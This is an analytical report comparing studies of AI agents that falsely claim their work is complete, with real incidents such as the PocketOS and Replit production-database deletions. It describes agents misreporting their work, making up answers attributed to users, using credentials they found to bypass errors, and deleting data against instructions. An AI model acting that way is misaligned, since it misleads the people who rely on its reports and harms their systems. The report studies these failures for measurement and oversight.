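In Incident-Arena, agents wrongly declared their work complete in more than half of all trials. Other benchmarks count false claims on more ordinary software work, such as adding a feature or reviewing code before a release. These benchmarks don't inject faults such as broken tools or machine preemption, so their rates of false claims give a baseline for the fault experiments.

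### Three rates of false success

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine recent models on 69 software projects of 5 to 15 steps each. In one project, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the Lua programming language, then upgrades it release by release to version 5.5. Each step is a request with a budget of two to four hours, and it starts from the code the same agent left. A step earns credit only if it passes every check in its hidden tests, and 65% of the steps failed.

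Zeng and colleagues then compared the grades with the agents' own reports. Claude Opus 5.5 read the closing messages from a sample of 2,157 steps, without being told which model wrote them or whether the step had passed. Agents reported the step as complete and mentioned no shortcomings in 52% of failed steps and 73% of passed steps. In another 26% of failed steps, they named a failing check or a missing feature and stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. In the rest of the failed steps, they cited the time limit (3%) or wrote no final report (19%).

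Out of every 1,000 steps, then, 650 fail, and agents report 338 of those as complete. They also report 256 of the 350 passed steps as complete. That makes 594 reports of completion, 338 of them wrong. Dividing the 338 false successes by three different totals gives three different rates:

| Rate | Calculation | Result | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures reported as success | 338 of 650 failures | 52% | Judging how candid an agent is about failure |
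| Success reports that are wrong | 338 of 594 reports | 57% | Deciding how far to trust a report |
| False successes among all runs | 338 of 1,000 steps | 34% | Estimating how often a user will be misled |

A report of completion is weak evidence in this benchmark. It lowers the chance that the step failed from 65% to 57%.

The share of success reports that are wrong and the share of steps that are false successes both depend heavily on how often the agent fails. Suppose another agent also claims success on 52% of its failed steps and 73% of its successful ones, but fails only one step in ten. Out of 1,000 steps, it would produce 52 false successes and 657 correct success reports. Only 7% of its success reports would be wrong, and only 5% of its steps would be false successes, although it would misreport the same share of its failures as the agents that Zeng and colleagues tested.

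### Differences between models and settings

Among the nine models, the share of completion reports that were wrong ranged from 26% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 82% for Grok 4.7, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 38%. Much of this spread comes from differences in ability, since Opus failed 43% of its steps, Fable 51% and Grok 86%. But the reports also differ in how informative they are. A completion report from Opus lowers the chance that the step failed from 43% to 26%, while one from Grok lowers it only from 86% to 82%.

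The two Claude models also disclosed their failures most often. Opus named a gap in 68% of its failed steps and Fable in 52%, while no other model did so in more than 37%. Opus therefore reported at most 32% of its failures as complete, and Fable at most 48%. Given their failure rates, false successes made up at most 14% of all Opus's steps and 24% of Fable's.

Some of these "false" reports are defensible. In about a fifth of the steps, the agent must speed up a software library, and it passes only if its code runs faster than a reference solution. In 88% of the failures on these steps, the code gave correct results but was not fast enough. An agent that has made a library several times faster without breaking it might reasonably call the job done. The labels also come from a language model. A second round of labeling on 209 steps matched the first 94.5% of the time, which measures consistency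 more than accuracy.

How often agents falsely claim success depends on the setting as well as the model. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs in which agents from eight model families handled simulated customer-service requests, such as changing a flight or returning a purchase, rather than coding tasks. A program checked the final state of the company's database, and Advani searched the closing messages of failed runs for phrases that claim success or admit failure. Human labels agreed with this method on 91.5% of a sample of 200. Agents claimed success in 45% of 393 failed airline runs, 47% of 895 failed retail runs, and 3% of 442 failed telecom runs.

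Across the three domains, 616 of 1,730 failures (36%) were false successes. Because the agents failed in fewer than one run in five, these were only 6% of all runs. If the agents claimed completion in every successful run, about 7% of their completion claims were wrong. Advani's agents and those in Multi-step SWE therefore reported a fairly similar share of their failures as successes, but a customer of Advani's agents would receive far fewer false reports.

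Advani's highest rate comes from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps for email, payments, shopping and music, mostly by writing code. At the end of a run, the agent writes "success" or "fail" to a database, so its claim needs no interpretation. Agents wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs that had an entry. The models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3, date from around 2024, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest.

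The rate also leaves out two groups of runs. Advani excluded two agent designs that always wrote "success" when they finished, and including them would have raised the rate. The other group was 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped partway through and wrote nothing. Counting those as failures without a claim would have lowered the rate.

### Reports of work that never happened

All the rates so far compare an agent's report with the outcome. An overclaim is a claim to have done more than the agent's own record shows. OverclaimBench, by Smyth and colleagues, measures overclaims by asking agents to review a set of files and checking which ones they opened.

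In the five reviews, agents turn a software team's backlog into a plan, check a collection of mathematical proofs, audit the security of a billing service, inspect an infrastructure configuration, and decide whether a payments service is ready for release. Each set of files fits in the context window of every model tested. The prompt asks the agent to state how it scoped its review and does not pressure it to claim completeness.

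A program searches the output of the agent's tools for lines that appear in only one of the files. It counts a file as opened if it finds one such line, so a long file counts even if the agent read only the top of it. Smyth and colleagues ran 12 models 20 times on each review. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three reviews involving code, which left 1,140 runs.

In 774 of them (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unopened. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the agent's report alongside the list of files it had skipped:

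| Report after an incomplete review | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to have reviewed everything | 409 | 52.8% |
| Does not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admits the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues call the first two outcomes misleading. Together they make up 80.4% of incomplete reviews and 55% of all runs. The misleading share of incomplete reviews ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Only the 409 explicit claims are overclaims in the strict sense, because an agent that doesn't mention a gap has not claimed to have done the missing work. Grok 4.6, for example, misled users in 76% of its incomplete reviews but made an explicit false claim in only 10%.

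By the same counts, at least 53% of the claims of a complete review were false. Agents made 409 false claims, and they opened every file in 366 runs, so at most 366 claims could have been true.

To test whether these gaps matter, Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each set of files, such as a flaw visible only by connecting several files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects they should have reported, 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that had opened every file. Agents reported a defect 83% of the time when all the evidence for it had reached them, and 2% of the time when any of it had not. The 1.8 ratio is only a rough measure of harm, because agents overclaimed more on some reviews than on others and some defects were harder to find.

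Agents that admitted a gap missed the largest share of defects, 76.8%. Admitting a gap is therefore no sign of thorough work, but it lets the user know that someone still has to check the remaining files.

These rates are probably higher than in everyday reviews. Smyth and colleagues made the scenarios demanding after finding that smaller sets of files did not reliably produce the behavior. They tuned the scenarios mainly against Claude Opus.

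*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) also checked agents' reports against the record, and found a much lower rate of contradicted claims. Coding agents had to build or improve other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs or one that proves theorems. They could test their work on a few sample cases but were scored on separate, hidden cases. In 50 runs that started from scratch, 42 agents wrote a final report, 23 of those claimed completion, and the record contradicted six of the claims. In 25 runs that started from a working agent, 19 wrote a report, 17 claimed completion, and the record contradicted three.

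In one of the nine cases, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output for both sample cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. In another, Qwen3.6 said its web-research agent was complete and validated and that every citation worked. One round earlier, the grader had given both sample cases 5 points out of 100 and reported no matching citations. All 21 reports in which agents admitted a failure or an unfinished part were consistent with the record.

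The low rate does not mean that most of the completion claims were true. Wang, Qian and colleagues counted a report as unsupported only if the agent's own record contradicted it, so failing the hidden cases was not enough. Only three of the 50 agents built from scratch scored above 50 out of 100 on those cases, so at least 20 of the 23 completion claims described an agent that scored 50 or less. By the standard of Multi-step SWE, nearly all of these claims would be false successes, although only six were counted as overclaims.

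In a third group of tasks, the coding agents added features to existing agents such as OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Wang, Qian and colleagues found that in 13 of the 33 runs that delivered anything, the modified agent reported outcomes that its own logs or files contradicted. One reported that it had applied a change to the user's files exactly once, when it had not applied it at all. A developer who has a coding agent modify another agent can therefore get false reports from both. The samples are small, and AI assistants proposed the labels, which the researchers then reviewed.

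### Reports that rest on the agent's own tests

Many false successes in coding involve no overclaim, because the agent ran tests and they passed. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) measured how reliably such passing tests indicate success. Ten coding agents worked on 73 features drawn from the histories of real repositories. Each feature grows over 2 to 10 stages, and agents receive the specification for one stage at a time. They can write and run their own tests, but they don't see the results of the hidden tests.

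Agents passed the hidden tests for the new behavior in 50.4% of all stages. In 73.8% of stages, the last test the agent ran passed, and the success rate in those stages was 52.7%, about two points above the overall rate. About 35% of all stages ended with a passing self-test but failed the hidden tests, and these stages made up 70% of all failures.

The problem is often that agents base their tests on the same misreading of the specification as their code. In 239 stages that came first or directly followed a passed stage, the agent's tests touched every requirement and passed, but the code still failed the hidden tests. More than half of these failures came from wrong logic or a misread specification. The hidden tests seem to have been fair. One of the researchers examined 60 of these stages and found that the first expectation the code missed was explicit in a specification in 34, followed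 from the specifications in 12, and followed from the existing code in 14.

Zeng and colleagues describe a similar case in Multi-step SWE. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a web page layout program that passed every public test but got the size of floating elements wrong. Two public tests covered these elements, compared with 22 hidden tests. Agents that passed the same steps had usually checked their work against something independent. For instance, on a task that required software for encrypted connections, a successful run of Claude Opus 5.5 found and built a standard conformance test suite, then fixed the bugs it exposed. An unsuccessful run of Gemini 4 Argon had tested only against one existing program.

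Agents' own tests are least informative after an earlier mistake. When the previous stage had failed, agents still ended 713 stages with a passing test, but only 24.5% of those stages passed the hidden tests. After a failed stage, agents missed the earlier error in 94.9% of cases, according to labels from three language models. A researcher checked a sample of these labels. The agents' new tests seldom covered the old code, so the defect remained and broke the next extension too.

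A failing self-test was also a weak sign of whether the code worked. The last test failed in 367 stages, and in 321 of them the agent said the failure was unrelated or had existed before. The agent checked this in only 23 of those 321 stages, by running the same test on the original code. Some of these claims were right, since 45.2% of the 367 stages passed the hidden tests.

### Developers' own tests

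AI companies test models for false reports before release and publish some results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims". The first of these cards, *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, appeared in June.

One of Anthropic's tests gives the model a ready-made record of a coding session that contains failures a user would probably miss, such as failed tests or missing features. An open-ended prompt then asks the model to summarize the work, and the score is the share of summaries that omit the failures. Anthropic reported 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency that summarized the card.

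These rates are far below those in OverclaimBench, where Fable 5 gave a misleading report in 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews. In Anthropic's test, the failures are written in the record, and the model only has to mention them. In a file review, nothing in the record marks a file that the agent never opened, so the agent has to compare what it did with what the user asked. The model in Anthropic's test also did not spend an hour on the work it summarizes. The low rates are good evidence that recent Claude models report failures shown in the record, but poor evidence about failures that the agent has to discover.

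Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgment, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, that the model can pass on claims from subagents, the helper agents it starts, without verifying them. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that this model was less honest under pressure to lie than its other recent models, because it more often went along with system prompts that asked it to assert claims it knew to be false. An operator who instructs an agent always to sound confident might get more false reports from such a model, though Anthropic's finding is not specific to claims of completion.

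According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors in the company's coding traffic. Traffic reflects the work that users assign, but the mix of tasks changes over time, so models are harder to compare than on a fixed test.

### The results by denominator

The rates span a wide range, partly because each study divides by something different:

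| Study | Task | Out of | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Coding steps of two to four hours | Failed steps | Reported as complete | 52% |
| | | Reports of completion | Step had failed | 57% |
| | | All steps | Failed and reported as complete | 34% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Reviewing a set of files | Incomplete reviews | Misleading report | 80% |
| | | All reviews | Misleading report | 55% |
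| Advani | Operating personal apps (older models) | Failures with a status entry | Entry says "success" | 76% |
| | Customer service | Failures | Message claims success | 45% airline, 47% retail, 3% telecom |
| Wang, Qian and colleagues | Building an agent | Final reports | Record contradicts the report | 14% |
| | Improving an agent | Final reports | Record contradicts the report | 16% |
| Wang, Wu and colleagues | Extending a feature | Stages ending on a passing self-test | Failed the hidden tests | 47% |
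| Digital Applied, from Anthropic's card | Summarizing a supplied coding session (Fable 5) | Summaries | Failures left out | 4.6% |

The two 47% figures measure different things. In retail customer service, agents presented 47% of their failures as successes. In FeatureArc, 47% of the stages in which the agent's own last test had passed still failed.

### Why agents report success when they have failed

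Agents mostly stop because they judge the work to be finished. Lack of time explains little of the failure in Multi-step SWE, where only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit, and passing and failing attempts at the same step by the same model took about equally long. Lack of input space cannot explain the OverclaimBench results, because the files fit in the model's input.

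For coding tasks, the best-supported explanation is that agents check their work badly and believe the result. FeatureArc provides direct evidence, since the agent's tests passed in many stages where the hidden tests failed. Telling agents to test more may not be enough, because agents that write more tests from the same misreading of the task will reach the same wrong conclusion. When Wang, Qian and colleagues told agents to write extra cases and run the whole program on them, average scores rose from 39 to 49 on one task, within the normal variation between runs, and barely changed on another.

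Bad tests cannot explain the OverclaimBench results, though, because an agent needs no test to know which files it opened. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the cause is how training scores a model's attempts. A grader who sees only the final report cannot tell a complete review from a convincing claim of one, and may even score an agent that admits a gap lower than one that hides it. Smyth and colleagues also suggest a milder possible explanation, that training tasks were so easy that models always did the work they reported. Training then never taught models to distinguish finishing the work from saying they had, and false claims appeared only on longer jobs.

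They did not test either idea. The most direct support comes from OpenAI. It attributed its earlier model o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained o3 on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. In OverclaimBench, the later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 94% of their incomplete reviews. Perhaps what models learn from impossible tasks does not carry over to feasible but tedious ones, or perhaps the graders were only part of the cause.

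Multi-step SWE offers some indirect evidence that the model matters more than the harness. It ran Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and models from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and Xiaomi in Claude Code. The two Claude models reported a gap in their work in most of their failed steps, while the other three did so in at most 37%. Training is the most obvious explanation, but the models also differ in ability, and a more capable model may notice more of its own gaps. A cleaner test would train two copies of one model, changing only whether the grader compares the final report with the trajectory.

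Smyth and colleagues found that, within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were about as likely as weaker ones to mislead once they had left a review incomplete. When the researchers required six models to share the work with subagents, most of the models more often opened every file, but they still concealed that a review was incomplete in 83% to 100% of the cases where it was.

The evidence on how task difficulty affects false claims is mixed. Smyth and colleagues argue that false claims should become more tempting as the real work gets harder or more tedious, because claiming success always takes the same effort. In Advani's AppWorld runs, however, agents claimed success in 88% of failures on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest, often after very few actions on the easy ones. Those models are old, and an agent that fails an easy task may have misunderstood it without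 realizing.

Agents may also falsely claim success less often when someone can check. In the telecom domain, only 3% of failures were false successes. This was the only domain where the simulated customer could inspect the result, for instance by looking at the phone the agent had supposedly fixed. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because it rests on one domain with just 15 false successes, and that domain's tasks also differed from the rest in other ways.

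## Real development sessions and reported incidents

Developers rarely have hidden tests for their own projects, so someone has to notice when an agent's report is wrong. Records of real sessions show the problems developers noticed, and some researchers have searched these records for problems developers missed. Public incident reports cover far fewer cases, mostly ones where the damage was too large to overlook.

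### Finding failures through complaints

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public code repositories for *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. The sessions date from September 2024 to April 2026. About 14,800 came from files saved by SpecStory, a tool that exports agent conversations. The rest came from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers agreed to have logged. In about 12,200 sessions the agent worked inside a code editor such as Cursor, and in the other 8,300 it worked from the command line, mostly as Claude Code.

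The researchers counted a failure only if the developer objected to the agent's work or corrected it. GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because an objection in the eighth turn may refer to an instruction in the third, and listed every such episode with quotations. A second pass by the same model rejected 46% of the candidates, most often because the agent had supposedly failed to do something that the log might not have recorded. This left 16,118 episodes. Two people checked 200 of them and judged 93% to be genuine.

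An episode can take more than one form, so the percentages here add up to about 130%:

| Form of failure | Example | All episodes | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | Kept asking for confirmation after the developer said not to | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread the request | Built infinite scrolling when the developer wanted page buttons | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
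| Misreported its own work | Confirmed that a feature was complete when a database column was missing | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | Added a test that expected the wrong year | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | Blamed old settings for errors that were in the source files | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Went beyond the request | Changed a slide's layout when asked why it looked that way | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
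| Issued a malformed command | Used syntax from one command shell in another | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

### A share of complaints

The 22.58% figure for misreporting is a share of the problems that developers raised, and corresponds to about 3,640 episodes. If each episode had come from a different session, 18% of sessions would have contained one. Some sessions contain several, so the share of sessions with a detected false report is lower. The share with any false report could still be higher, because developers do not complain about false reports they believe.

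The method is also more likely to detect some forms of failure than others. A developer can see at once that an agent has asked a question it was told not to ask, but may not find out until the next day that a feature the agent called finished does not work. By then the session is over, and the complaint may never appear in the log.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of problems per user message fell while misreporting's share of them rose. The larger share does not mean that agents misreported more often. For example, if 1,000 messages once led to 100 problems, including 20 false reports, and later led to 50 problems, including 13 false reports, the share would rise from 20% to 26% while the number of false reports fell by about a third.

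The rise in misreporting's share of problems is uncertain. Misreporting makes up more of the problems in command-line sessions, which are concentrated in the later months. When Tang and colleagues analyzed command-line and editor sessions separately, the share rose in both, but neither rise was larger than chance could explain. The shift toward command-line sessions may also account for part of the overall fall in problems, since they had 0.051 problems per message, compared with 0.132 in editor sessions.

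Malformed commands were the rarest form, with about 460 episodes. They included wrong file paths, commands meant for a different operating system and checks run against the wrong target. Agents corrected a fifth of them without help, probably because the shell reported the error immediately.

The 2.87% is a poor estimate of how often services time out or machines disappear. The category covers mistakes in how the agent used its environment, and a developer has no reason to object when an agent retries a failed request and carries on. These errors tended to recur. When two consecutive sessions in the same repository both had problems, an execution error in the second was 4.1 times as likely as usual if the first also had one. That would fit a cause that persists until someone changes the setup, such as a machine with the wrong shell.

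### A random sample of reports

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) also measured false reports that nobody had complained about in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat and took one report from each session that had one. They excluded 32 reports that were out of scope or unclear, which left 435. One researcher compared each report with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another checked the result. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it asserted more than the records could support. An agent's failure to run a test did not by itself make a claim unfaithful.

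Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Of these, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. With a sample this size, chance alone could move the overall figure between about 33% and 42%.

Reports that contain an unfaithful claim usually contain faithful ones too. Yang and colleagues tested their detector, FaithDetector, on 409 of the reports, which contained 2,356 claims that they could judge as faithful or unfaithful. The published scores imply that roughly 480 of these claims, or one in five, were unfaithful.

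Claims that the researchers could not settle did not count against a report, so 37.24% is probably a little low. The sample included only one report per session, so a report from a long session, which may have produced dozens, was less likely to be included than one from a short session. The sample is also limited to developers who had opted into public logging and to sessions from January to April 2026. Claude models wrote about 95% of the responses in SWE-chat whose model is known, and Anthropic has released several newer models since.

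### Four kinds of false claim

To find out what agents get wrong, Yang and colleagues turned to a different set of cases, in which a user challenged a report and the agent then admitted the error. They found these by starting from 1,221 episodes that Tang and colleagues had labeled as misreporting. The two studies therefore overlap, and the second is not independent evidence that the problem is common. The researchers sorted 339 claims into four categories, with a few claims in more than one:

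| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent updated one form, then reported that all changes were in place, but the page also had separate controls that it had not touched |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The agent added four to-do items to six and reported 14 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent said that a program prints no closing message in test mode, and the user showed it doing so |
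| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent said that its fix was already in a pull request that had been merged an hour before it wrote the fix |

Many of these reports were based on real work. In the to-do case, the agent created all four items and only miscounted the total, so an oracle that checked the files would have passed the task.

In some cases, an implicit fault arose without an experimenter injecting it. One agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed, but for an older version, and the new one had not started to build. A stale "all tests passed" message is misleading in the same way. Another agent created the misleading output itself. It ran a linter, a program that checks code for errors, and filtered out everything except the line giving the number of files checked. It then reported that everything was clean, but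 that line appears whether or not the linter finds errors.

### A push to the wrong repository

In one of these cases, a user asked an agent to update an existing pull request that had conflicts with the main code. The agent merged the changes and ran 225 tests, which passed. It then pushed a branch and reported "Done." When the user looked at the pull request, the conflicts were still there.

The pull request came from a contributor's fork, a separate copy of the repository under the contributor's account, but the agent had pushed to a new branch in the main repository. After the user objected, the agent checked which branch the pull request followed and pushed again under that branch's name, but the pull request did not change. It eventually worked out that it was pushing to the wrong repository, added a connection to the fork and pushed the merged code there. It then checked that the pull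 request pointed to the new commit and could be merged.

Every tool call in the first attempt succeeded, the tests passed, and the code host accepted the push, so a monitor watching for errors would have found none. An oracle that queried the code host for the commit at the head of the pull request would have caught the mistake immediately. The agent could have caught it the same way, but it ran that query only after the user complained.

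### What it takes to put a claim right

Yang and colleagues followed 286 of the admitted cases from the false report until the user and agent had finished dealing with it:

| Follow-up per case | Mean | Median | One case in ten exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further user turns | 4.3 | 3 | 9 |
| Tool calls | 35 | 19 | 86 |
| Recorded agent time | 12.7 minutes | 5.6 minutes | 32.3 minutes |

The averages are well above the medians because a few cases took much longer than the rest. The time covers only the model's responses and the tools it ran, not the minutes the user spent reading, testing and typing, which probably cost more.

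The false claim caused only some of this effort. In the pull request case, most of the work went into delivering the code, which the agent would have had to do anyway. If the agent had reported that it could not tell whether the pull request had changed, the user would still have needed another exchange or two. The figures also exclude the most damaging kind of case, in which nobody challenges the claim and someone bases further work on it.

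Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.3% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.9% of randomly chosen messages from other sessions. Part of that gap must come from the broken software, because users would have been annoyed by a fix that did not work even if the agent had never called it finished.

### Severe cases, and OpenAI's own traffic

A third group, the AI research lab Transluce, applied a much stricter standard in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), which examined 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and Transluce's own staff. Claude Opus 5 judged whether the agent had oversold its work, meaning that a reasonable user would get a better impression of the work than the evidence supported, when an accurate account was easy to give. Overselling counted as severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences, such as hiding that untested code had gone live. GPT-5.6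 Sol then argued against each severe verdict, and the researchers refined the rules where the two models disagreed. Severe overselling appeared in 1.8% of sessions.

In the GPT-6 Astra system card (2026), OpenAI publishes figures based on 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to Codex. OpenAI removed the last turn of each conversation and had the new model write a replacement, while another model simulated the tool responses. A monitor then read the new model's reasoning and labeled any misbehavior by category and severity. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes the general method, in which the developer later checks its forecasts against real traffic.

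The monitor gave low-severity flags to 13.62% of GPT-6 Astra's tasks and 19.46% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In its earlier card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes overstated confidence and overclaimed success as the typical low-severity problems. But the flags cover 11 categories, including attempts to get around restrictions, so the share of tasks flagged for a misleading report can't exceed these figures and is probably lower. Flags for more serious behavior were rare, at 0.063% for Astra and 0.135% for Sol.

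| Source | Out of | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Problems that developers raised | The agent misreported its work | 22.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | Randomly sampled reports | At least one unfaithful claim | 37.2% |
| Transluce | Sessions | Severe overselling | 1.8% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated final turns | Any low-severity misbehavior | 19.5% |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Simulated final turns | Any low-severity misbehavior | 13.6% |

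These results are compatible. Yang and colleagues counted a wrong total in a to-do list as an error, though Transluce would not have called it severe. OpenAI's monitor covered a single turn by newer models, used by people who build such models professionally. Together they suggest that small false claims are common in agents' reports and that flagrant or damaging ones are rare, but the results cannot be combined into one rate.

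OpenAI's figures may also make its models look better than they are, because a model that suspects a test may behave better. Astra's reasoning showed that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% of the original traffic. After OpenAI removed those tasks, it found a similar gap between the two models, but only for the more serious flags.

The Astra card also includes a simple fault experiment. OpenAI gave each model a task that would normally require a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and checked whether the final message mentioned this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as Astra. On coding tasks chosen to tempt a model into misrepresenting its work, Sol did so four times as often. OpenAI ran both tests without the instructions that discourage such behavior in its products.

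### Recorded cases that began with a fault

Neither study of SWE-chat counts how many false reports followed a broken tool, but individual cases show that it happens. In one that Transluce rated severe, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a planned feature and save the answers for other agents to follow. The tool for asking questions was broken, and all 16 calls returned a message that the user had answered but did not include an answer. After each call, the agent settled on a specific choice and attributed it to the user. It then committed a file of about a dozen decisions. The user, who had never seen a question, asked where the answers had come from, and the agent admitted making them up.

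This is an implicit fault followed by an overclaim. It is unusually well documented because the record contains all 16 empty responses. It was also easy to detect, since an empty response is a more obvious sign of a fault than a stale number.

Other agents responded to explicit errors with actions nobody had authorized. OpenAI describes a user who told GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines by name. The agent could not find those names where it looked, so it picked three other machines, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of the machines might be gone. In another session, a job could not read its files in cloud storage, so the agent searched one machine for stored credentials and copied them to another to get the job running again.

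OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did something similar in the simulation. When an application refused a request to add test users, the model used an administrator's connection to write them directly into the database. In all three cases the error was accurate and the agent should have stopped and asked, as with ImpasseBench's persistent barriers. ImpasseBench's agents mostly wasted steps, but the agents in these three cases had the access to do damage.

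### PocketOS

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote on X that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a staging environment (a copy of the system for testing) when it ran into a credential mismatch. By his account, it found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the production data, and deleting it also removed Railway's backups of the volume.

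Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed the deletion and said that the company had restored the data and changed the interface so that such deletions no longer happen immediately. A hosting provider can see that a request arrived with a valid token and what it deleted, but not the agent's task, its instructions or the error it had just met. Those details, including the credential mismatch, rest on Crane's account of the session. Crane, Cursor and Railway are all interested parties, because each was responsible for some of the safeguards that failed.

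Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and published its reply, in which it said that it had guessed instead of checking and listed the rules it had broken. The reply is weak evidence of the cause, though many readers took it as a confession. Models keep no memory between requests, so the agent wrote the explanation from the same history that anyone else could read, in answer to a question that assumed it had done wrong. An admission of guessing is the natural reply to such a question, whether or not a guess led to the deletion. Listing the rules does not show that they played any part in the agent's reasoning at the time.

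Similarly, agents explaining software sometimes present causes they have not established. Yang and colleagues found this in 25 of the 339 claims they categorized.

The full trajectory, including any reasoning the model wrote before it sent the request, would be better evidence. Researchers could also replay the session up to the credential error many times, with a simulated hosting provider, and count how often the agent deletes the volume. If it did so in one run out of 500, bad luck and an overly permissive token would explain more of the incident than if it did so in 400.

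### Replit

In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a service for building software by chatting with an AI, deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data, called this unacceptable and announced that the service would separate development and production databases.

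Lemkin asked whether the data could be recovered, and the agent said it could not, because Replit's rollback feature would not work for this database. Lemkin tried the feature anyway, and it restored the data. The agent had falsely reported a failure, as the Gemini CLI agent did in one of the bug reports behind ABTest when it claimed to have lost a user's files.

The agent also said it had deleted the data because it panicked when the database appeared to be empty. If so, the incident began when the agent misread an ordinary tool result, but the only source for this is the agent's own explanation, the same kind that Crane received. Lemkin reported other false statements from before the deletion, including invented test results, and these did not need a disruption to trigger them.

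### Comparing the cases

The cases differ both in how they began and in whether the agent misreported what it had done:

| Case | What the agent met first | What it did | False report |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | A credential mismatch, by the founder's account | Deleted the production database | None described; it admitted the deletion when asked |
| Replit | An apparently empty database, by the agent's account | Deleted the production database | Said the data could not be restored |
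| Three virtual machines | Names that it could not find | Wiped three other machines | None described |
| Planning interview | A question tool that returned blank answers | Wrote decisions for the user | Presented them as the user's own |
| Login system, from Tang and colleagues | No fault described | Changed the configuration so that it replaced the store of user accounts | None described |

Of the three agents that destroyed data after encountering something unexpected, only Replit's is known to have made a false report about it, so the size of the damage does not reliably show whether an agent reported honestly. The false report in the planning case did little damage because the user noticed the invented file and the agent reverted it.

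Individual incidents don't show how often agents cause damage. The closest thing to a rate comes from Tang and colleagues, who found 11 episodes of damage that was hard to reverse, or about one for every 1,900 sessions. In most of them, the agent crossed an explicit limit, for example by rewriting a project's history and deleting unsaved work. Five of the 11 affected systems outside the project, as at PocketOS. The rate is rough because GPT-5.4 matched the human labels for severity only 64% of the time, and a developer who lost a database might not have published the session.

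A single case also cannot show that the fault caused the damage, because nobody observed the same session without the credential error. The PocketOS deletion required a token with broad permissions, a file where the agent could find it, and an interface that deleted data immediately, so it does not show that Cursor or Claude was more dangerous than other agents with the same access. The scale of a deletion does not reveal its cause or severity either. An agent deleted 48,000 files in September 2026, but that figure does not show whether the files had backups or whether the agent met an error first.

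## Detecting failures and false claims from run records

People noticed the deletions at PocketOS and Replit because the damage was obvious. Most failed runs look ordinary while running, so anyone relying on the record has to work out whether and where something went wrong.

### When a failure becomes visible

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, annotated 1,794 runs of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, of which 1,184 failed. The runs came from seven models, each in three harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and people checked them and made the final decisions. They marked three points in each failed run:

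| Point | What it marks | Median step |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive error | The mistake that led to the eventual failure | 7 |
| Point of no return | The step after which the agent never got back on course | About 12 |
| First visible sign | The first output that shows something is wrong | About 16 |

The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so the decisive error usually came in roughly the first quarter of the run and went unnoticed for about ten steps.

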